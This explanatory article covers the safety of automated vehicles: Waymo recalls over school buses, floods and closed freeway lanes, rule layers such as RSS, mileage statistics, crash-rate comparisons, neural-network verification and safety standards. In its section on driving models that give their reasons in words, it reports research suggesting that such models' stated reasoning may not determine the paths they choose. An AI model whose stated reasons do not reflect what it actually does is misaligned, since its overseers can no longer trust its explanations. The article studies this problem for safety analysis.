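The law depends on whether the signals are on, but a car has to work that out from what its sensors can detect. A stop arm faces forwards and backwards. If the sign is 45 centimetres wide, it is 18 pixels wide in the image from a camera 50 metres straight ahead with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. At the same distance but 80 degrees to one side, it is only three pixels wide.

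The Atlanta car came from the right, where the body of the bus would have hidden the stop arm on its left side. The red warning lights face forwards and backwards, so they are hard to see from a side street. A person there could still work out that the signals were probably on, because the crossing arm was out and students were leaving the bus. A detector that relies only on the lights and stop sign would have little evidence that the signals were on. But this may not explain the violation, because the car stopped at first and later drove down the side of the bus where the stop arm was.

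Flashing also makes the lights harder to detect. If a lamp is lit half the time, it is dark in about half of all camera frames, so the software needs to combine frames over at least one full flash cycle. It also has to distinguish lights that are off from lights that are blocked from view. If a passing van blocks the signals, the car should keep treating them as on until it gets a clear view of them.

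Waymo's cars have had a similar problem at junctions. On 19 November 2026, the company filed a recall over how its cars respond to police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. The recall came after a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions and something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). An officer's directions still apply when the car can't see the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

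Staying stopped is harder than stopping, because the car has to keep making the right decision. Suppose that it checks once a second whether it may go, and has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the signals are off. If the errors are independent, the chance that it leaves too early during a 30-second stop is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Requiring three such conclusions in a row would cut this to about 0.003% if the errors were independent, and would add a few seconds to the wait. But errors from a blocked view or a mistaken prediction tend to last, so all three conclusions could be wrong for the same reason. Waiting for much stronger evidence can also cause problems, because a bus may break down with its stop arm out, and a car that waited indefinitely would block the road behind it.

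Asking a person is sensible in such cases, but that person can also be wrong. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant in Michigan answered "No". In its December letter, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software and its remote assistants use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

A car can also recognise a hazard correctly and respond to it badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software lacked a firm enough rule about what to do after detecting the water, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

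Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and, as an interim remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. A written limit like this can take effect the same day, as this one did, and doesn't require the car to judge how deep the water is. But it has to cover far more than the hazard. If one restricted hour in 50 would have brought a car to a flood, the limit cancels 49 harmless hours of service for each dangerous one. The limit can also be too narrow. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

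Waymo's cars also made mistakes at roadworks. In April, six drove past signs closing motorway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Because the cars run identical software, one would expect several to make the same mistake.

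Waymo addressed both explanations by improving its cars' recognition of construction zones, raising the zones' priority over other hazards, and making cars slow down when they might be in one. Its cars began returning to motorways on 25 June. But on 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed part of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

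On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any motorway in the state. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The restriction remains until Waymo shows that its corrections work, but the company may still test on motorways with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo then suspended driverless motorway trips in its other markets. On 19 November, it filed another recall over closed lanes while still working on the remedy.

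### Manuals and enforced limits

Waymo can enforce a limit on its robotaxis because it owns the cars and controls where they go. Tesla's manuals advised against using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, but Tesla had not enforced this. The advice could have prevented the Williston and Delray Beach crashes only if the drivers had read, remembered and followed it.

Tesla could have enforced that limit using a map that shows whether a road has junctions, without the car having to recognise a trailer. Drivers would have lost a feature that many of them liked on roads where it usually worked, which may be why Tesla left the choice to them.

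Ford's BlueCruise does enforce a limit by allowing hands-free steering only on approved motorways, but the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia still happened. Such a limit only keeps a system away from hazards outside its operational design domain, and a stopped car on an approved motorway is within that domain. Roadworks can also appear on a road that was suitable the day before. Waymo can put planned closures on its maps, but the car has to recognise the cones when a closure is unplanned.

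### Adding written rules to a learned planner

One proposed bridge between the two kinds of rule is to let a learned planner suggest a path and have a separate layer of written rules check it. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns ideas such as "do not hit the car in front" into formulas. For a stationary vehicle ahead, the minimum safe distance is

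*d* = *v* × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*² + (*v* + *a* × *t*)² ÷ 2*b*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is its response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, and *b* is the braking it can reliably apply afterwards. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the distance is about 43 metres. If the car gets closer than that, it must brake, regardless of the learned planner's output.

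An engineer can read this rule, check the arithmetic and change a number in one place. But RSS is mainly about avoiding collisions, and a car can pass a school bus without hitting anything. Waymo told NHTSA that no collisions had occurred and that its cars remained fully able to detect and avoid people as they passed the buses. A layer that checked only for collisions would probably have approved most of those paths. RSS also requires caution where something blocks the view, so it might have slowed the cars, but the law required them to stay where they were.

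A rule layer could include the school bus law, requiring the car to stay stopped if a school bus has stopped and the car has not confirmed that the bus's signals are off. Applying this rule still depends on a learned detector to recognise the bus and the state of its signals. If the detector fails to recognise 1% of school buses, and wrongly reports the signals as off for 3% of the rest, the rule, though written correctly, fails at about 4% of stops.

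Waymo gave two explanations for the roadworks incidents, and such a layer would help with only one of them. A rule that ranks the closure higher would stop a car that recognises a closed lane but enters it to avoid something else, but it would never apply if the car didn't recognise the closure. Ranking the closure above everything else would be a mistake, because entering a closed but empty lane is better than hitting a person in the open one. Engineers would have to write that exception and many others, and a car that wrongly detected a person in its lane could still drive into roadworks under that exception.

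### Models that give their reasons in words

Another approach is to train a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path. For example, it might write "school bus with flashing lights, so remain stopped" and then produce a path with a speed of zero. In principle, engineers could give such a model the text of each state's law, and if it passed a stopped school bus, an investigator could read its reasoning. Both uses require the written reasoning to affect the driving, but a network could choose the path from the images and produce a sensible explanation that had no influence on that choice.

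*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. It tested driving models trained to reason in words before planning. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to their planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and route caused large drops. The researchers suggested that the reasoning was a by-product of training and did not determine the path. These were research models tested on recorded and simulated driving, so the result may not apply to every design.

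Nvidia tried to tie a model's stated reasoning to its planned path in Alpamayo-R1, also in 2025. It rewarded the model in training when the two matched, and reported that this made them 37% more consistent. But two outputs can agree without one causing the other. A better test is to change the words and keep the images the same. If an engineer replaces "lights flashing" with "lights off" and the planned path stays the same, the path did not depend on that sentence.

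Of the school-bus cases, the Austin incident of January 2026 comes closest to a car stating its reason on a public road, although the words were a question to a person and may have come from a fixed template. The car's driving matched the exchange, since it waited for an answer and then drove on. Investigators could read exactly what the car had asked and what the assistant had replied, far more than the Williston records showed. But the answer was wrong, and a car that faithfully follows its stated reasons will also follow wrong ones. The NTSB may explain the assistant's mistake, though its final report will probably take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

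## What testing and proof can establish

Investigators could read the Austin car's exchange with its remote assistant only after the car had passed the bus. Engineers would rather find such errors before a car goes on the road. One way is verification, which checks a system against a specification, which is a precise statement of required behaviour. A specification for brakes could be "Stop from 50 km/h within 15 metres on a dry road", but nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian from the brightness of two million pixels.

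### Specifying a pedestrian

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of cars' electronic systems, assumes that engineers specify every safety requirement in full and then check each stage of the design against the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined how much of the standard's software process would still work for a trained network, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. A network that detects pedestrians lacks a specification, and engineers cannot read its software. The missing specification alone rules out about half of the methods for verification and testing. Unreadable software alone rules out three quarters of the verification methods but leaves nearly all the testing methods usable.

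A training set can't replace a specification, because it doesn't define the correct answer for pictures outside it. People can still tell when a particular answer is wrong, since they know what a pedestrian looks like. Testers can therefore check a detector on examples without a specification, but they can't show that it is right about all other pictures.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing partial specifications, which state some of what must be true. Each of their examples is useful but has limits:

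| Kind of statement | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | Anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian | Leaves out a person in a wheelchair |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall | Also true of a dustbin |
| Invariant | Moving the picture one pixel to the right doesn't change the answer | After enough moves, the person is out of the picture |
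| Context | A figure in a shop window is not a pedestrian | The software has to recognise the window |

The sufficient condition also depends on words such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Context rules can also be simply wrong, like Uber's assumption about where people cross the road.

Engineers can still use partial specifications to look for gaps in the training data, or to check the detector's output while the car is driving. For example, if the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car could fall back on a simple written rule that treats any object under 8 feet tall as a person. That works only if the confidence score is low when the detector is likely to be wrong, and fog can make those scores less reliable.

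Another option is to give the safety-critical component a simpler task. A planner might need only a signal that there is an object ahead, and Salay and Czarnecki suggest that engineers may be able to specify "object" completely and program a detector for it without machine learning. This seems optimistic for a car at motorway speed, which would then brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

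### How many miles without a death

If nobody can specify the behaviour, the obvious alternative is to drive the car and count what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to go. Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *r*. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet must drive so far that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

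(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

For a very small *r*, the logarithm of 1 − *r* is almost exactly −*r*, so

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

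This only shows that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks slowly as the count grows. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this requires about 96 deaths ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)²), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, measuring the injury rate to within 20% takes about 125 million miles. Showing that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do takes under 4 million miles, if nobody is injured in that distance.

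The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles in Phoenix, those miles are very little evidence of how safely it drives in snow.

### Surprises that testing hasn't found

Testing is supposed to make cars safer as well as measure their safety, since engineers fix the problems it reveals. How well this works depends on how many different things can go wrong. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, compares two fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One fleet could meet 100 kinds of surprise, and the other 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. Each fleet drives a billion test miles and so meets about 1,000 surprises.

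| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing them | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The second fleet has gained almost nothing from a billion miles of testing. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed because the rare cases together make up much of the total.

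A developer can estimate which kind of fleet it has. By a standard rule, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly

kinds seen exactly once ÷ total surprises seen

In the second fleet, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the next surprise is 99% likely to be of a new kind. In the first fleet, almost every kind has turned up several times, so the chance of a new kind is close to zero. Outsiders would learn more from the published share of one-off surprises than from another million miles of driving. But that share depends on how engineers divide surprises into kinds. A ladder and a stepladder might be one kind or two, and engineers can only decide which by looking at how the network behaves.

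Learning can also shorten the tail. Koopman wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation would help. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and fixing one kind fixes its whole group. After a billion miles, the developer would have seen about 63% of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. Occupancy networks are an attempt at this sort of fix, because they register a gate arm without identifying it.

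### When the software changes

The mileage formula treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, but robotaxi companies often replace their software. If an update counts as a new driver, the mileage count restarts at zero. Keeping the old miles assumes that the update made nothing worse. That assumption failed for Waymo's August 2025 release, after which its cars began classifying themselves as being in the way of school buses.

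Suppose a release drives 12 million miles before the next one replaces it. If it has no serious crashes, the formula limits its true rate to at most 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 per million miles. Human drivers on the same kind of roads have about 0.21, so this record wouldn't show that the release has a lower rate than they do. Injury crashes are more common, so they would give an earlier warning. At Waymo's average rate, the release would have about eight of them. If it were three times as dangerous as its predecessors, it would have about 24, and the increase would be hard to miss. But a fault that affects only one rare situation would not change the count noticeably.

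### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Real driverless cars have accumulated miles much faster than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars could have. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance. The company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish deaths as a separate category.

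For injuries, Waymo reports large reductions. It compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes in the same cities, leaves out motorways, and adjusts the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. On this basis its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 for average drivers covering the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash:

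| Crashes with any injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found a similar reduction, 80% in injury crashes, in a 2024 study that covered only 7.1 million miles.

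These are a company's figures about its own product, so an independent check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that has not yet been peer reviewed. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that a person would never report to the police, so the researchers read each crash narrative and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

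Judging narratives is subjective, but the result could hold despite quite a lot of error. The cars would have had about 200 crashes at the human rate. If the researchers had wrongly left out another 64 crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower than the human rate.

The reduction varied widely by city, at 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The San Francisco figure may understate the reduction, because the human comparison covers the whole urban area while Waymo drove mostly in the denser parts.

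The study also has some evidence on false braking. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and another vehicle ran into them 40% less often. If they often braked for nothing, other drivers would probably hit them more than they hit each other. This doesn't rule out false braking, but it suggests that Waymo's low crash rate doesn't depend on a large number of dangerous false stops.

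### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) complains that the average driver is a poor standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A rough estimate is still possible using a figure cited by Kalra and Paddock, that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. Even if the share were as high for all injury crashes, and excluding the drinking drivers removed no miles from the total, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 70% below the remaining drivers' rate.

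Waymo's figures show three serious crashes in 271 million miles, about a twentieth of the human rate in the cities where it operates. A group called Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York City's for-hire vehicles. Miller (2026) disputes this in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*. The claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures, because New York's for-hire drivers would have to be more than 20 times safer than the average driver in those cities. Waymo's count could be slightly low, because it lists a crash's severity as unknown until it gets the police report, but that wouldn't explain so large a difference.

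The IIHS's own, more serious criticism is that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Of the robotaxi companies, only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, so nobody outside Zoox or Avride can say whether their cars are safer than human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves no common yardstick for safety claims. Teoh and his colleagues also call their method unsustainable, because three researchers can't keep reading every crash narrative as fleets grow.

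### Faults that a good average can hide

Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate, but their software could still have a serious fault. A fault that caused one serious crash every 100 million miles would roughly double Waymo's rate of serious crashes, from 0.01 to 0.02 per million miles, and the rate would still be about 90% below the human one. The fault would have caused two or three crashes by now, too few to stand out in the statistics, though an engineer who investigated each crash might well find the fault.

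The comparisons also leave out many perception errors. Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 incidents as "not a crash", such as running over small debris or being struck by a parking gate arm. They excluded another 88 because they happened off public roads, such as in garages and hotel driveways. Both choices are right for a comparison with police records, which wouldn't include such incidents either, but they mean that misjudging parking gates doesn't affect a car's results. The figures also omit cases where a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Neither study covers motorways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

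An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but the cars in a fleet run the same software and can fail together. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman imagines a power cut that puts out every traffic light in a city. If 98% of the cars respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 has 20 cars in trouble at once, perhaps while fire engines are trying to get through. Twenty cars failing on 20 different days would look the same in the annual figures but do much less harm.

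For these reasons, Koopman treats a reduction in total harm as only the starting point in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*. Waymo's position is closer to his than its marketing would lead readers to expect. The company says its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it decides this separately before each release.

### Scenarios and simulation

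Waiting for rare situations to happen is slow, so engineers stage them on a track or in a simulator. If situation *i* comes up *f*ᵢ times per mile, and the car crashes in a share *p*ᵢ of simulated runs, then

crashes per mile = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … 

If a trailer crosses the road ahead once every 100,000 miles and the car hits it in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs, that situation adds two crashes per 100 million miles to the estimated crash rate. The simulated runs take an afternoon, while encountering 1,000 such trailers on the road would take about 100 million miles of driving. But the estimate only adds up crashes from the situations on the tester's list, so it is always too low by an unknown amount.

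A list of test scenes can't be complete. Suppose a scene has ten features, such as the weather, the angle of a truck and the colour of its side, and each can take five values. That makes about 9.8 million combinations. At ten seconds each, 1,000 computers could test them all in a little over a day. With 20 features, the same computers would need about 30,000 years.

Software testers usually avoid this problem by covering every pair of values instead of every combination, which takes only a few dozen tests here. That is enough when faults depend on one or two conditions, but Waymo's collision with the pole in Phoenix depended on four at once. A set of 45 tests has only about a 7% chance of including any particular combination of four values.

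Testers also divide situations into groups that they expect the software to treat alike, and try a few from each. This is reasonable for ordinary code, because a programmer can see where the code branches. But the situations a network treats alike may be nothing like the groups a person would choose. Alcorn and colleagues found that turning an object by 8 degrees could change the label a network gave it, so a test every 30 degrees might miss an angle at which the network mislabels the object.

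Simulators have a further problem with perception. Many give the planner a list of objects, which tests how the car drives but assumes, as Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash did, that it has detected everything. Testing the detector in simulation requires artificial images and lidar echoes, and the detector might do better or worse on those than on real ones. Replaying recorded data avoids this, but once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recording no longer matches its position.

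Waymo has simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes that kill people now. Human mistakes caused every crash in the sample, so the results provide no evidence about mistakes that only software would make.

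### Proving something about a network

Testing tries one input at a time. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a set at once. Take a detector with a single neuron and a picture of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with brightness from 0 to 1. The neuron calculates

output = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

and the detector reports a truck if the output is above 0.4. For a picture with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the output is 0.8. Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1. The output is lowest when *x*₁ falls to 0.5 and *x*₂ rises to 0.5, which gives 0.5. It is highest at 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 1.1. The whole range is above 0.4, so the detector reports a truck for every one of the infinitely many pictures in the set. That is a proof, and no number of tests could provide it.

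If the pixels can change by up to 0.2, the lowest output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The property is then false, and the picture (0.4, 0.6) is a counterexample.

With more neurons, these ranges become too wide. Suppose two neurons always output the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges must allow for anything from −1 to 1. Verification tools narrow the ranges by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron is active or outputs zero. Forty undecided neurons give about a trillion cases, so the tools try to rule out most of them in bulk.

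Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. A typical problem consists of a picture of a handwritten digit, a small amount by which its pixels may change, and a time limit. Each set may take up to six hours, which averages 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof is worse than no proof. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

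The problems include Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels square. A picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels from a car's camera has 512 times as many pixels, and the car has several cameras and combines frames over time. One tool, NNV, has a method that scales better to large networks, but that method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The main limitation of the proofs is how little they cover, and faster computers would not remove it. A typical proof starts from a labelled picture and shows that the answer stays the same for pictures almost identical to it. If each pixel may change by one brightness step in 255, the set contains more pictures than anyone could test, yet two successive frames from a moving car usually differ by more than that. A side-on trailer changes thousands of pixels by dozens of steps, so proofs that start from pictures of an empty road or the back of a truck do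 not cover it.

A robust detector can also be wrong. One that outputs "no truck" for every picture is perfectly robust, and so is one that classifies a trailer as sky with high confidence.

Proof is more useful when the inputs have a plain meaning. Another set of problems in the competition uses networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks take five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers can write a rule like "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, advise a turn" and check that the networks follow it over a whole range of distances. A car's planner could have similar rules, with the distance to an obstacle as an input, but the proof would be useful only to the extent that the perception system measured that distance accurately.

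### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug. The car at Williston had neither, as far as anyone knows. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker has to reduce the known hazards, look for the conditions that trigger them, and give evidence that the unknown ones are rare enough. A crossing trailer in 2016 was a known hazard by this definition, because the industry knew that its braking systems didn't respond to crossing trailers.

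Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the learned parts, makers should derive a network's requirements from the car's safety requirements, manage training and test data as carefully as other parts of the design, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. This fills some of the gap that Salay and Czarnecki found, though it can't define "pedestrian".

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, which Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists what the argument must address but sets no pass mark. An invented fragment for pedestrians might look like this:

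| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At 30 mph, the car can stop if it detects a person 35 metres away | Braking tests | The road is icy |
| The detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 | No misses among 30,000 people in the test data | The data contain hardly anyone pushing a bicycle |
| The car slows down when its cameras can't see well | Tests in fog and glare | Dust looks different from fog |
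| Engineers will find out about misses after launch | Review of every near-collision | Most misses lead to no near-collision |

The figure of 30,000 is 3 ÷ 0.0001, from the same formula as the 275 million miles. It applies only to the overall miss rate for people like those in the test data. If 300 of the 30,000 were wearing dark clothes at night, finding all 300 would show only that the detector misses fewer than one in 100 such people. If a safety case gives only the overall figure, readers can't see where the evidence is weakest, so a good assessor would ask for the results for each group.

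The main advantage of a safety case over a mileage figure is that it states its assumptions, so other people can challenge them. Its weakness is that the people who write it want to conclude that the system is safe. Waymo says it evaluates every release candidate against its approval criteria, so the release that caused the school-bus violations presumably passed. Outsiders can't check which claim in the safety case was wrong, because the full document isn't public.

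Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that existing standards concentrate on reducing the risk from identified hazards and carry over assumptions from vehicles with a human in charge. A human driver deals with surprises, keeps to the system's limits, and knows when to bend a rule. Without a driver, the software has to do all of this, and it is much harder to list everything that might go wrong. Koopman (2024) therefore defines acceptable safety as meeting every constraint in a set, so a low crash total can't compensate for breaking one of them.

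### Who checks the car before it goes on sale

In the United States, none of these standards is compulsory. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. No federal standard sets a level of performance for a robotaxi's perception system, so the maker doesn't have to certify that system. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits.

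Europe, Japan and many other places use type approval, in which an authority must approve a car model before anyone can sell it. The authority can demand evidence while the maker still has a strong reason to provide it. But approval doesn't solve the specification problem, because a car that brakes for a dummy on a test track may not brake for a person on the road. Frequent software updates also mean that the system in use may soon differ from the one that was approved.

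UN rules for type approval have moved towards auditing the maker as well as testing the car. The 2020 UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers Level 3 systems on motorways, already combined the two. The UN's vehicle-rules forum has since drafted a regulation for automated driving in general, which was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and monitoring after launch. It has one version for countries with type approval and another for countries such as the United States, which would still have to write it into national law.

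For driver assistance, the NTSB has asked for a much simpler check. After the Williston crash, it recommended in H-17-38 that NHTSA develop a way to verify that makers of Level 2 systems include safeguards that limit the systems' use to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA answered that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" and would act if it found a trend of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed. In its Delray Beach report of January 2020, the NTSB classified this response as unacceptable.

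Tesla disagreed with the idea behind the recommendation. It told the NTSB that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. It also said Autopilot was safe on undivided roads if the driver paid attention.

NHTSA's approach of waiting for evidence has some advantages, since a fixed test can go out of date and the agency doesn't have to guess which faults will matter. But it is unusually easy to check whether a system will switch on where it shouldn't, because the check doesn't require anyone to define a pedestrian in pixels. The maker states that it designed the system for motorways without cross traffic, and the NTSB points out that cars can already detect what type of road they are on. At any time in the nearly three years between the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, an inspector could have spent an afternoon driving to a road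 with junctions and trying to turn the system on.
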